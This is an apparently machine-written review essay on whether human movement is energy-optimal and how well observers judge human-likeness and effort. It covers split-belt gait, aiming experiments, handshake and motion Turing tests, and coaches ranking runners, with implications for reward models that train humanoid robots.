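Walkers can observe the gaits they choose among, but people cannot observe how their own muscles divide the work. In *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal*, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles as they pulled in different directions, and a computer calculated the resulting force in real time. The researchers could then change a muscle's effect by changing the calculation.

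In one test, the researchers set the contribution of a single muscle to zero, as if it were paralysed. Somebody minimizing effort would stop using it and make up the lost force with muscles that still worked. The subjects instead activated all the muscles more strongly, including the useless one. In another test, the researchers made one muscle's force unusually erratic, so that relying on it made the subjects less accurate. The subjects kept using that muscle too, as they did when the researchers actually weakened a muscle.

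These experiments gave people limited time to adapt, so they cannot rule out slow learning over weeks. Other evidence suggests that fixed muscle groupings keep people from reaching the optimum. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* examined how the elbow and shoulder muscles share the work of producing a force at the hand. A formula that minimized the effort of muscle groups predicted muscle activity better than one that minimized the effort of individual muscles. If the nervous system activates muscles in groups, some will contract when they are not needed.

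Effort still influences how people move. The review *Neuromuscular control* reports that muscle activity and energy use both fall as people learn new tasks, but that formulas based on effort often fail to predict how strongly people tense opposing muscles. Tensing the muscles on both sides of a joint stiffens it against a sudden push, and a formula that leaves out the push will count this tension as wasted effort. Activity in the useless muscle in De Rugy's experiment is harder to justify, because the calculated force did not depend on that muscle.

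A robot that imitates motion recordings does not copy this particular waste, only whatever the habit does to the visible movement.

### When even steps use more energy

Evenness is one of the features that people most readily associate with a healthy walk. A split-belt treadmill, which has a separate belt for each foot, separates it from economy. Sánchez, Simha and colleagues (2021), in *Using asymmetry to your advantage*, ran the left belt at 1.5 metres per second and the right one at 0.5, and had 15 people walk on them for 45 minutes. They measured the unevenness of the steps as

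asymmetry = (fast-belt step − slow-belt step) / (fast-belt step + slow-belt step)

which is zero when the two steps are equally long.

The fast belt can reduce the work a walker's muscles do. If the foot lands well forward on the belt and brakes, the belt pulls the leg backward and adds energy to the body. To benefit, the walker has to take longer steps on the fast belt than on the slow one, which makes the gait uneven.

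People start out uneven in the wrong direction, with much shorter steps on the fast belt. For a group the course of learning roughly followed

asymmetry after s strides = 0.033 − 0.31 × e^(−s/20) − 0.15 × e^(−s/347)

The middle term decays within a couple of minutes, and the last one takes about half an hour. The formula gives zero, meaning equal steps, at about 525 strides, or some ten minutes into the walk at these subjects' pace. Most earlier experiments lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so they stopped just as the steps became equal, and many researchers concluded that people were aiming for equal steps.

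Sánchez's subjects continued past that point. After 45 minutes their asymmetry was 0.030, equivalent to steps of 51.5 and 48.5 centimetres for a person whose steps average 50. Their energy use above that of standing fell by a further 7% between minute 15 and minute 45, and the work done by the leg on the fast belt was still falling when the experiment ended. The subjects whose steps changed most in this direction also tended to reduce their energy use most.

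No comparison group took even steps for the full 45 minutes, so part of the 7% may have come from better timing or from relaxing muscles. Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same research group that partly addresses this problem. Visual feedback guided people through different degrees of asymmetry, and they used less energy with longer steps on the fast belt than with equal steps. When the guidance stopped, they chose the uneven gait.

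People walking on split-belt treadmills may never fully reach the gait that uses the least energy. Simulated walkers that minimize energy alone take steps that are far more uneven than people's, so people either need even longer to learn or are also trying to achieve something else. *The dual timescales of gait adaptation* suggests that people adjust their stability first and their energy use only later. McAllister and colleagues also report that the step lengths people settle on match a compromise between metabolic energy and mechanical work better than they match either alone.

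Whether a gait counts as symmetric depends on which part of the body one watches. *The Landscape of Movement Control in Locomotion* points out that to keep the body moving smoothly on a treadmill whose two belts run at different speeds, the legs have to move quite differently from each other. A rater watching the trunk could therefore disagree with one watching the knees about which gait is more symmetric.

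### Uneven bodies

On a normal treadmill, with two similar legs, making people walk unevenly does raise their energy use. *Reduced joint motion supersedes asymmetry in explaining increased metabolic demand during walking* (2021) cites experiments that found this for both the length and the timing of steps. The preference for an even gait is therefore right for most of the people whom raters see. But the reason it is right lies in the legs being alike, as a simple formula shows. Let x be the share of the work that one leg does, and suppose that

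energy = A × x² + B × (1 − x)²

where A and B say how expensive work is for each leg. Energy is lowest when x = B/(A + B). With A and B both 1, each leg should do half. If the first leg has an artificial foot that makes its work three times as expensive, A is 3 and the leg should do only a quarter. The total is then 0.75. An even split would bring it to 1.00, a third more.

Computer models of prosthetic walking point in the same direction. In 2016 Handford and Srinivasan optimized the movements of a simulated person together with the motor of an artificial ankle, and found that the person used less energy when the program allowed an uneven gait. Such results depend on the model's formula for muscle energy, and real users also care about pain and about trusting the artificial leg. Experiments on people suggest at least that making a gait look normal does not guarantee lower energy use. Robotic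 prostheses that strengthen the push from the impaired side do not consistently reduce energy use, according to *Reduced joint motion supersedes asymmetry in explaining increased metabolic demand during walking*. From its own data on people walking with a mechanical restriction, the paper concludes that the loss of joint motion explains the extra energy use better than the unevenness does. Someone watching a limp may therefore blame its unevenness for extra energy use that a stiff joint causes.

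Therapists usually train stroke patients to walk in a normal-looking way and expect energy use to fall as a result. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment that reversed this order. It used a treadmill whose speed depended on how evenly patients stepped, and when even steps came to take less energy, most of the patients moved toward them. Nobody yet knows whether patients limp in the first place to save energy.

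A new humanoid robot usually has two identical legs, so rewarding it for even steps will seldom cause problems. But after one knee motor has worn out, the same reward would encourage the robot to keep loading the weak leg.

### Aiming when a miss costs points

In the walking experiments, researchers had to guess what people wanted, but in experiments on aiming they set the goal themselves by paying people to meet it. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003), in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements*, had people touch a small circle on a screen in under 0.7 seconds for 100 points. A second circle overlapped the first, and touching it could lose them as many as 500 points. Nobody can hit an exact spot at that speed, so the best place to aim depends on how widely a person's touches scatter.

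A simplified version shows how. Suppose that the target is a strip 10 millimetres wide and worth 100 points, that a touch anywhere to the left of it costs 500 points, and that a touch to the right counts for nothing. The touches scatter around the aim point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. Then

average points = 100 × chance of hitting the target − 500 × chance of landing to its left

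| Aim, in millimetres right of the centre | Hits the target | Lands to the left | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 10.6% | 26 |
| 2 | 73% | 4.0% | 53 |
| 2.9 | 68% | 2.4% | 56 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.2% | 53 |

Setting the slope of the average to zero gives the best aim point:

shift = (standard deviation)² / width × ln(1 + penalty/reward)

The best aiming point here is 16/10 × ln 6, or 2.9 millimetres, to the right of the target's middle. For a person with a less steady hand, whose standard deviation is 5 millimetres, it is 4.5 millimetres to the right. Someone who aims at the middle earns less than half as much as the best player but hits the target more often, so an onlooker who does not know about the penalty would think the best player is the worse shot.

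Trommershäuser and her colleagues measured each person's scatter, calculated the best aim point from it, and found that people shifted their aim about as far as they should and earned close to the maximum. This is impressive because people had to account for their own scatter without being told how large it was. But earnings alone are a lenient test. In the example, a player whose aim is off by a millimetre in either direction still collects about 95% of the possible points.

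The original layouts also made the task easier because they were symmetric about a line through the two circles. The best aim point had to lie on that line, so people only had to choose how far along it to aim. Wu, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2006), in *Limits to human movement planning in tasks with asymmetric gain landscapes*, used arrangements of targets and penalties with no such line of symmetry. People who had done nearly as well as possible with symmetric layouts fell short of the optimum with these.

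Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015) found a similar limit in timing. Their subjects tried to press a button at a chosen moment, and their points depended on when they pressed. When the points fell off equally on both sides of the best moment, people timed their presses well. In the asymmetric versions, the points rose steadily toward a limit, and a press beyond it earned nothing. People should have left a safety margin before the limit that matched the scatter of their own presses. They left too little and lost points by going over. Pressing a button takes the same effort at any moment, so saving energy cannot explain the error. The same researchers reported in 2016 that nine days of practice, with 2,250 attempts, did not remove it.

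Many physical tasks have this kind of payoff, which rises up to a limit and then drops. Someone carrying a full cup arrives sooner by walking faster, until they walk fast enough to spill it. If people operate too close to such limits, a machine that reproduces their timing will too. Their margin could happen to suit the machine if its movements vary less than theirs, but if its movements vary more, it will exceed the limit more often than people do.

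### Whether every movement is optimal for something

A defender of optimality can answer all these experiments by adding another term to the cost being minimized. The downhill walkers may have been minimizing their risk of falling, the outdoor walkers may have disliked unfamiliar steps, and the button-pressers may have enjoyed a gamble. Some such cost always exists, because any behaviour is optimal under a formula that gives 0 to whatever the person did and 1 to everything else. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any goal fits any behaviour if one may choose the person's biases freely. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* reviews mechanical, metabolic, muscular and comfort-based costs and finds no consensus on what belongs in the formula, so the field has no agreed list that would rule out convenient additions.

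The objection is logically correct, but it makes the claim of optimality empty. If a cost can be added after every failure, "people move optimally" no longer predicts how they will move next. An added cost is justified if it predicts something the experimenter has not yet seen, and several kinds of evidence can test whether it does.

One way to test for a preference is to change how much extra energy it requires. A walker who is willing to use 5% more energy to keep her usual step rate, for whatever reason, should keep it when it requires 3% more and give it up when it requires 10% more. McAllister and colleagues recommend this kind of test, measuring how much extra energy people will use for stability or comfort. The walkers in Simha and colleagues' experiment did not respond at all while the energy penalty was rising, which is not how people behave when they knowingly use extra energy to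 get something they want.

A sharper test keeps the energy each gait requires the same and changes only what the person has experienced. If people prefer their old gait, they should return to it as soon as they are free to, even after a few minutes with another one. If they had never discovered the alternative, they should switch and stay with it. After practising with the metronome, the walkers switched. Unfamiliarity may have been a hidden penalty that this practice removed, but a penalty that disappears after a few minutes is hard to distinguish from not having learned yet, and a robot need not account for it in either case. In Kistemaker's reaching experiments, by contrast, people who had practised the path that required less effort went back to their straight one, which suggests a preference or a fixed rule.

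Hunter's downhill walkers have completed only half of this test, since they tried the relaxed gait at the experimenters' request. If people chose it freely afterwards, their usual gait would look like a habit. If they dropped it at once, that would be stronger evidence for stability than any of the stability measures has provided so far.

Asking people can help too, if the questions separate preference from effort. In *Energy expenditure does not solely explain step length–width choices during walking*, Antos, Kording and Gordon had 15 people choose between pairs of step patterns. Only seven ranked the patterns in the same order by preference as by how much energy they thought each took. The other eight preferred some patterns that seemed more tiring to them. Misjudging the effort can't explain those choices, so they must have wanted something other than to save energy.

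In the timing game, people did well when the points were symmetric, which suggests that they understood the task. But with symmetric points the best moment is in the middle however much someone likes risk, so doing well there doesn't reveal anyone's taste for it. The nine days of practice don't show whether people liked risk or misjudged the scatter in their timing, since either could persist through practice. One could test this by showing people the average score they would have earned with a wider margin, then letting them continue. Those who had misjudged their scatter should widen their margin, while those who liked the risk should keep the margin they had.

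All of these tests require an experimenter to intervene. If Simha and colleagues had stopped before switching on the metronome, they could not have used their recordings to distinguish the 11 walkers from people who had tried every gait and preferred this one.

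## Perception experiments on what makes a movement look human

A rater who watches a few seconds of video has only the visible movement to judge from and cannot intervene as an experimenter can. Psychologists have studied what people can learn from movement alone by removing almost everything else from what viewers see.

### A dozen moving dots

In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them moving in the dark. Viewers saw only about a dozen bright dots, yet they reported vivid impressions of people walking, running and dancing. The effect depends on motion. In Michael Bach's online demonstration *Biological Motion*, the dots form no recognizable shape until the film starts.

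*Up, Down, Right, Left*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Niko Troje showed people a walker made of 11 dots for two seconds, hidden among 100 random dots, and asked which way it was facing. They almost always answered correctly. They could still tell when he scrambled the positions of the 11 dots so that they no longer formed a body, but not when he turned the display upside down. Troje concluded that people rely on the motion of individual dots, mainly those on the feet. He asked about direction rather than naturalness, but if people also pay most attention to the feet when judging naturalness, they may overlook wasteful movements of the trunk or arms.

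The dots also don't show muscle effort. Two walkers whose joints move identically produce identical films, even if one uses more energy by tensing opposing muscles at the knee.

### A dot that seems to keep a steady speed

People are also sensitive to how speed changes during a movement. In *Biological Movements Look Uniform*, Viviani and Stucchi (1992) showed people a dot that slowed on tight curves, as a drawing hand does. The dot seemed to move uniformly, although its speed varied by more than 200%. A dot moving at constant speed looked strongly uneven, and the illusion persisted even after people had watched true constant speed.

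An ellipse shows where a variation of that size comes from. Under the two-thirds power law, speed grows with the cube root of the curve's radius. For an ellipse of length L and width W, the radius is W²/(2L) at the tips and L²/(2W) in the middle of the long sides, so

fastest speed / slowest speed = (L³/W³)^(1/3) = L/W

On an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, the dot moves three times as fast along the sides as around the tips.

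Desperati and Stucchi (1995), in *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological motion*, had people adjust a dot moving around an ellipse until its speed looked constant, while either following it with their eyes or looking at a fixed point. The speed that looked constant actually rose and fell, much as it does in human movement, and this illusion was largely the same in both conditions. Desperati and Stucchi suggest that the visual system has implicit knowledge of the limits on human movement. But a lamp swinging gently in an ellipse on a long cord speeds up and slows down in the same way, so people might also have learned this pattern from watching objects.

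Whatever its origin, this sensitivity can mislead people who rate a machine's movement. A robot that sprays paint along a curve needs a constant speed to lay an even coat, but to an observer it would seem to speed up at the bends. A robot that slowed at the bends, as a human hand does, would look steadier but leave too much paint there.

In *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions*, Cook, Saygin and colleagues (2009) studied the bell-shaped speed profile of a reach. They animated a hand with blends of minimum-jerk and constant-speed motion and asked people which of two animations looked less natural. Peak speed is 1.875 times the average in pure minimum-jerk motion and 1.44 times the average in a half-and-half blend. Non-autistic adults were more sensitive to changes in the hand's speed profile than to similar changes in a falling ball's. Autistic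 adults did not show this difference, so raters may vary in what they notice.

People can therefore tell a minimum-jerk movement from one at constant speed. This doesn't show that they perceive jerk, because minimizing any of several other quantities predicts almost the same bell-shaped speed profile for an ordinary reach. Someone who prefers that profile may be responding to any of these quantities, or may just be familiar with it from seeing many reaches.

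### Impossible jumps

Physical feasibility is a substantive objective that viewers might be able to judge directly, because everyone has watched bodies fall. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps and measured which ones viewers detected. Viewers noticed many of them, but detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added accelerations more easily than added decelerations.

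Once a jumper is in the air, only gravity and a little air resistance can change the velocity of the body as a whole. For a 70-kilogram jumper to gain or lose an extra 0.3 metres per second in any direction, something would have to supply a push of 70 × 0.3 = 21 newton-seconds. These changes are all equally impossible, but a reward model that learned from these viewers would penalize some more than others. The viewers' choices do contain information about feasibility, so training on them could remove the most visible errors and leave the rest.

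### Handshakes with a person, a program or a mixture

People can feel forces in a handshake that they cannot see in a video. Nisky, Avraham and Karniel described three tests of human-like handshakes in a 2012 paper, which Nautilus reprinted as *Man or Machine?* Two volunteers each hold the handle of a robotic device. One of them, the interrogator, feels forces from the other person, a computer program or a mixture of the two. After every two handshakes, the interrogator says which felt more human.

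The simplest test compares a program with a person and grades it by

grade = 2 × share of trials in which the interrogator picks the program

A program that nobody can tell from a person wins half the time and scores 1. The researchers tried three very simple programs, and all scored close to zero because the interrogators nearly always recognized the person. To compare the programs with one another, they had to make the person harder to recognize, so they added noise, a rapid irregular shaking, to the human handshake. A program's score is then 1 minus the share of noise at which person and program feel equally human. If a handshake that is 30% noise feels just as human as the program, the program scores 0.7. The noise makes a handshake feel less human and is used only for measurement. The third test mixes the programs with the human handshake in varying proportions.

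One program behaved like a spring, and another like a spring with a damper, which also resisted fast movement. The third added up three slow waves and ignored the interrogator's movements. The plain spring came last in both the noise test and the mixing test. The damped spring came first in one test, and the program that ignored its partner came first in the other. With only five interrogators in each test, the winners could differ by chance. The researchers suggest that people who like to lead a handshake prefer a partner who yields, whereas people who follow prefer one who takes the initiative. If so, averaging their answers into a single score for human-likeness would hide the difference.

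The noise was nearly the same kind of signal as the one from the program that ignored its partner, but it had five waves instead of three, at 2.5 to 3.5 cycles per second instead of 1.5 to 2.5. The researchers chose the higher range to lie above normal human movement. But *Human-Robot Handshaking* (Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters, 2021) lists measurements of real handshakes that average between 2.4 and 4.2 cycles per second, depending on the study and the occasion. Many people therefore shake hands as fast as the noise did, so it may have felt inhuman because it was out of step with the interrogator rather than because it was too fast.

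In *Toward perceiving robots as humans*, Avraham, Nisky and colleagues (2012) used the noise test on three more elaborate programs. One recorded the interrogator's movement and played it back. Another learned a formula for the force by regression. The third simulated opposing muscles and was the only one explicitly designed to keep the force between the two hands low. The playback and the learned formula tied for most human, and according to Prasad and colleagues both did much better than the muscle model. Avraham's team argued that better settings might improve the muscle model.

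A partner that feels human is also not necessarily useful. Nisky and colleagues cite an experiment by Reed and Peshkin (2008) on a task in which two people sharing a handle reach targets faster than one person alone. When a robot imitated a human partner, participants believed they were working with a person but performed worse than human pairs. The human pairs had divided the work between them, and the robot's imitation did not produce this division.

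Smooth movement, which people often rate highly in robots, can even reveal that the mover is a machine. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* describes a virtual reality game in which people mirrored a partner's movements, or led while the partner mirrored theirs. They correctly identified the partner as a person or a program in about 74% of interactions. Two participants were always right, and six were wrong most of the time. Their errors depended on differences in acceleration, and the researchers suspect participants noticed that the program could not keep up rapid changes of speed. Designing the program only for low jerk would have made it easier to recognize.

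### Finding the way in a video game

By 2021, programs trained by trial and error could reliably find their way around large video-game levels. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested whether such programs also looked human. Sixty judges watched pairs of videos of a game character running to a target and said which was more likely to show a human player. One group of thirty compared people with a "hybrid" program, which received a coarse depth image of its surroundings, and picked the person 84% of the time. The other thirty compared people with a "symbolic" program, which received only a few numbers about its position and the target, and picked the person 77% of the time.

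Both programs had learned to reach the target reliably, and their training had rewarded them for getting there quickly, but this was not enough to make them look human. Human players stopped at the end to switch off the recording, a cue unrelated to navigation, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds of the players' videos.

Both groups also compared the two programs directly, judging the hybrid program more human 78% of the time in one group and 62% in the other. These figures do not fit a single scale of human-likeness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people's 84% win rate against the hybrid program puts them 1.66 above it, and their 77% win rate against the symbolic program puts them 1.21 above that one. The symbolic program should then score 0.45 higher than the hybrid, and judges should pick the hybrid only 39% of the time. The groups consisted of different people who saw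 different videos, which may explain part of the mismatch. But the two groups also disagreed about the same pair of programs, and Devlin and colleagues suspect that judgments depend on what else a judge has just seen. A reward model that gives each movement one fixed score cannot represent this effect.

The team also trained classifiers to tell humans from programs. The best were right 85% of the time using only the character's position, and one had the same design as a typical discriminator in imitation learning. But all the classifiers did poorly at predicting which of the two programs judges would find more human. The researchers advised against using the classifiers as rewards, because a program in training can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. Motion priors reduce this problem by retraining the discriminator as the character improves.

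*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga et al., 2022) and *Navigates Like Me* (Milani et al., 2023) studied a later program that judges could not reliably tell from a person, and analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices. These included how smoothly the character moved and whether it bumped into things. Avoiding collisions is part of navigating well, but turning smoothly need not be. The 2021 programs could turn only by fixed angles such as 30, 45 or 90 degrees, so they could look jerky even on a short and safe route.

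### Robots and people in the same digital body

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of this kind for humanoid robots. The researchers made 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of robots, from videos of robots at competitions and exhibitions, simulated robots, volunteers and people on YouTube. Of the robot clips, 257 showed real machines and 243 came from simulation. A computer program estimated the pose in every frame and transferred it to the same plain digital human body, so that people could judge the movement without seeing metal limbs or exposed joints.

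Thirty raters each scored all 1,000 clips in random order, which took them almost 17 hours on average. They considered posture, rhythm and coordination, and rated each clip from 0 (completely inhuman) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person's motion). Li's team then discarded five raters' scores and averaged those of the other 25. The table gives some of the results.

| Movement | People | Simulated robots | Real robots |
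|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | not listed | 2.61 |
| Sitting | 4.18 | not listed | 2.63 |
| Skiing | 3.13 | not listed | 1.76 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.50 | 2.26 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 2.70 | 1.79 |
| Running | 3.73 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 2.41 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.97 | 1.20 |

Real robots came closest to people in slow or regular movements and did worst in fast ones. Simulated robots also scored far below people, even though their clips came from recordings of people who had jumped and boxed perfectly well, which another project had adapted to a robot's joints. In all five movements with figures for both kinds of robot, the gap between people and simulated robots was more than half the gap between people and real ones. For jumping, the gaps were 2.46 and 3.23 points. These results make it less certain that real robots scored low in jumping and boxing, which demand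 power and balance, because raters detected physical weakness.

Most of what raters disliked may therefore have come from fitting human movement to a differently built body, or from how the clips were made, rather than from weak motors or poor balance. The groups contain different clips, so subtracting their averages can't isolate the causes. An adapted jump may also break the laws of physics by floating or sliding, and raters could have been right to mark it down for that. To find out, the team would need to compare the scores with measured forces and errors.

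### How much the raters agreed

*Towards Motion Turing Test* reports in its supplement that the team dropped raters who were in the worst quarter on both of two measures of agreement with the group. The first was the average squared difference between a rater's scores and the group's mean scores. The second was the rank correlation with those means, which is 1 if a rater puts the clips in the same order as the group and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

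The remaining 25 raters had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the group, and their scores typically differed from the group mean by about one point. That is large for a single rater, since the scores for people and robots differed by only 1.3 points in walking. Averaging over 25 raters makes the final scores much steadier, but the averages describe only what the raters had in common.

The five discarded raters still had an average correlation of 0.40, so they were not scoring at random. Some may have been careless, but others may have been discarded because they looked at something most raters ignored, such as wasted effort instead of rhythm. All 30 raters were students or researchers between 20 and 30 years old.

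### Why people do not score five

Actual people averaged only 3.13 for skiing and 3.47 for dancing on a scale where the top score, 5, means "indistinguishable from human." Apart from occasional mistakes, they should have scored 5. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues report that when a person operated a robot arm with a simple rod for a hand, its handshakes scored only 6.8 out of 10 for human-likeness.

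One likely reason for the skiing scores is that the digital body had no skis and no snow beneath it, so raters saw a figure gliding along with bent knees and almost no steps. Even skilled skiing looks strange this way, though the skier is keeping balance at speed. Many raters may also have had little experience of skiing. Dancers often move in deliberately unusual ways, and some imitate machines. The scores for both activities are consistent with raters judging how closely a movement resembled the way people typically move.

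Raters also scored a robot from outside the main collection, XPeng's humanoid IRON, released in November 2025. Its average of 4.36 is higher than people's average in 11 of the 12 kinds of movement for which the team lists one, all except jumping. Since IRON cannot move more like a person than people do, its score may reflect an especially familiar movement or cleaner clips than most. A robot trained to raise such scores could likewise move closer to the raters' idea of a typical person and score higher than real people.

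### People who move like robots

Li's team also asked volunteers to imitate the stiffness of humanoid robots. Clips of these imitations received scores that partly overlapped with the robots' scores, and in some pairs of dances the person and the robot scored nearly the same. The human half of the collection seems to include these clips, which would have lowered some of the human averages.

The imitators had the same muscles, tendons and sense of balance as when they moved normally, so their scores fell because they had changed their style. Stiff dancing may well take more energy or make a fall more likely, but nobody measured either, and the scores would have been just as low if it did neither. Li and colleagues suggest that true human-likeness also involves intention and the ability to adapt. A five-second clip of a completed movement offers little evidence of adaptability, because nothing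 unexpected happens to the mover.

### A pose estimator built for people

Every judgment in the test also depends on the program that converted video into poses, which was designed for human bodies. Li's team chose it because programs made for robots worked on some robot models and failed on others. To check it, they marked 14 joints by hand in 50 robot videos. The program's average error was 28 pixels, compared with 58 to 66 for three alternatives. If a robot 1.3 metres tall appears 500 pixels tall, 28 pixels is about 7 centimetres.

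A constant error of that size would hardly matter to a rater, because the figure would still move smoothly. An error that changed from frame to frame would look like trembling, which raters would attribute to the robot. The program could also make the robot's movement look more human than it is. It has learned how human bodies move, so it may fill in a human-looking pose when a robot's limb is blurred or hidden. Hand-marked joints in a flat picture cannot show which effect is stronger, because they do not test depth or the smoothness of the motion.

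The selection of clips adds a further bias. The team inspected 1,110 candidates frame by frame for trembling, distorted bodies and poses impossible for a person, and kept the best 500 robot clips. This removed many of the program's errors, but it could also have removed correct poses of robots that bend in ways people cannot, the movements that human experience is least useful for judging.

The team could use the simulated robots to measure the program's influence, because the simulator provides their exact joint angles. They could transfer those angles directly to the digital body, estimate the same movements from video as before, and have raters score both versions. If the direct versions scored higher, errors in estimating the robots' poses would explain part of the published gap between robots and people. If they scored lower, the program would have been making the robots look more human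 than they are.

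## Observers' rankings compared with measured effort

To find out whether observers notice wasted effort, researchers need to measure something about a mover and compare the measurement with what observers judge by eye. People are good at judging the weight of a box by watching somebody else lift it, but bad at judging how much oxygen a runner uses, even if they coach runners.

### The weight of a lifted box

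In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) showed 26 observers videotapes of a person lifting and carrying a box. As in Johansson's films of moving dots, the observers saw only 21 bright patches on the person and the box. They could still judge how heavy the box was.

Physics partly explains this success. Someone who holds a box out in front would tip forward unless the rest of the body moved back to balance it. For a person standing still,

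backward shift of the body = box mass × distance of the box in front of the feet / body mass

A 70-kilogram person holding a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of the feet has to shift back 5.7 centimetres to stay balanced, or 11.4 centimetres if the box weighs 20 kilograms. The psychologist Geoffrey Bingham describes this leaning as one of the cues to weight that Runeson and Frykholm proposed. Leaning is visible in a still picture, which may be why Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found that people judged weights impressively well from photographs.

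Lifting speed is a less reliable sign because the lifter controls it. Bingham notes that a lifter can try to make a box look heavier by lifting it slowly. *The limits of visual mass perception*, which examines the effects of lifting speed and the lifter's strength, suggests that observers may be accurate only in specific circumstances.

An observer who judged the weight of a box perfectly could still misjudge the lifter's effort. Two lifters with the same body mass have to lean equally far, but the box may be near the limit for one and easy for the other.

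### The more informative cue

Observers can also judge fairly well while relying on the wrong part of a movement. Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues (2005), in *Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting*, had ten people lift small, identical-looking boxes weighing between 50 and 850 grams, without knowing the weight in advance. On average, the time the hand spent gripping the box before lifting it accounted for 34% of the variation in weight, the duration of the lift for 19%, and the time taken to put the box down for 8%.

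The researchers then filmed an actor's hand lifting such boxes and changed the speed of each part of the film separately. Varying the duration of the lifting and placing from half to one and a half times normal changed observers' judgments more than varying the duration of the grip from a tenth to five times normal. In a further experiment, most of this effect came from the lift. Observers therefore relied mainly on the lift, although the grip was a better guide to the weight. They may have found the grip hard to see, because it normally lasted less than a fifth of a second.

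In natural lifts, a long grip tends to go with a long lift, which is why observers can judge weight from the lift. A reward model trained on their answers would mostly measure how slowly a box rises. It would predict their answers well, but a robot could change its score by lifting the same box faster or slower.

### Five runners and 121 coaches

Robert Cochrum and his colleagues tested directly whether people can see how much energy a runner uses. They measured the oxygen consumption of five trained recreational runners at 3.57 metres per second, then filmed them on a treadmill from the front, side and rear. The most economical runner used 40.2 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body mass per minute, and the least economical used 49.4. The researchers had chosen the runners so that any two differed by at least 2 millilitres on this measure. They asked 121 coaches, from high school to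 international level, to rank the five from most to least economical.

Cochrum's dissertation, *Factors affecting running economy* (2014), reports that the coaches put 17.9% of the runners in the correct place, compared with the 20% expected from random ordering. Outside's *Don’t Judge a Runner’s Efficiency by Their Stride* gives the number of correct placements per coach, which the following table compares with chance.

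| Runners placed correctly | Random ordering | Coaches |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.8% | 0% |
| Three | 8.3% | 6% |
| Two | 16.7% | 12% |
| One or none | 74.2% | 82% |

Nobody can place exactly four of five runners correctly, because the remaining runner must then be in the correct place too. The two reports are consistent if nearly half of the coaches placed exactly one runner correctly.

The coaches scored slightly below chance, but the difference is too small to mean much. Someone who orders five runners at random places one correctly on average, with a standard deviation of one. For 121 such people, the expected total of correct placements is 121, with a standard deviation of 11. The coaches' total was about 108.

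Experience did not make the coaches more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and years of coaching was 0.12, and for years of competitive running it was −0.06, neither significantly different from zero. According to Outside, 40% of the coaches had a master's degree or a doctorate, but education made no difference, nor did certification or the level of the athletes they coached.

Counting exact placements is a crude way to score a ranking. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a coach who answers 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 places no runner correctly but still puts seven of the ten pairs in the right order. Since reward models learn from pairs, the share of pairs the coaches ordered correctly would be more useful. A greater weakness is that there were only five runners. If the most economical one happened to have an ungainly stride, that runner alone could have misled nearly every coach.

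### Whether large differences are visible

Neighbouring runners differed by between 2 and 3.2 millilitres, or roughly 4–8%, because the four gaps add up to 9.2 millilitres and each is at least 2. In their review *Running economy*, Barnes and Kilding (2015) report that the same runner's oxygen use can vary by 1.3–5% between tests, so repeated laboratory tests might not always put two neighbours in the same order. The least economical runner, however, used 23% more oxygen than the most economical.

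Even coaches who could see a difference of 23% in oxygen use but not one of 5% would probably place more runners correctly than the 17.9% that the real coaches managed. Suppose each coach's impression of a runner equals the true oxygen use plus a random error, and the errors are just large enough for coaches to order the two extreme runners correctly 75% of the time. If the runners are evenly spaced in oxygen use, these coaches would order two neighbours correctly only 57% of the time, but they would still place about 27% of the runners correctly. Either the real coaches could not order even the extreme runners this well, or something about these five runners cancelled out what they saw.

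An older test gives some support to the idea that observers can see large differences in efficiency. In *Prediction of running economy based on observation* (Raunig, 1989), a master's thesis from the University of Montana, coaches were reportedly no better at ranking trained runners. But according to *Outside*, they did recognize the runners as more efficient than a group of cyclists with less running experience.

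The coaches may have noticed that the cyclists did not move like runners and inferred that, like most people who seldom run, they were uneconomical, without seeing them waste energy. That inference is usually right because runners become more economical with practice. If the coaches reasoned this way, they were judging resemblance to trained runners. To test whether coaches judge economy or resemblance, researchers could show them trained runners and cyclists who use the same amount of oxygen. Coaches who still ranked the runners higher would be responding to style.

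### What a runner's technique reveals

Despite the coaches' failure, movement does contain information about energy use. Folland, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Running Technique is an Important Component of Running Economy and Performance*, recorded 97 runners, from recreational to elite, with ten motion-capture cameras while measuring the gases they breathed. Nineteen of 24 measures of technique correlated with the energy the runners used per kilometre. Three measures together explained 39% of the variation in energy use between runners: how far the pelvis rose and fell and how far the knee bent while a foot was on the ground, and how much the pelvis slowed at each landing.

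According to Outside, the coaches mostly looked for quick, short strides, little bounce, and a landing on the middle or front of the foot. Most of these cues do go with good economy. A correlation r can be converted into the share of pairs of runners that one could order correctly from that cue alone:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This assumes that both quantities follow bell curves. The table applies it to the correlations that Folland and colleagues found, leaving out their signs.

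| Sign of an economical runner | Correlation with energy use | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis rises and falls less | 0.53 | 68% |
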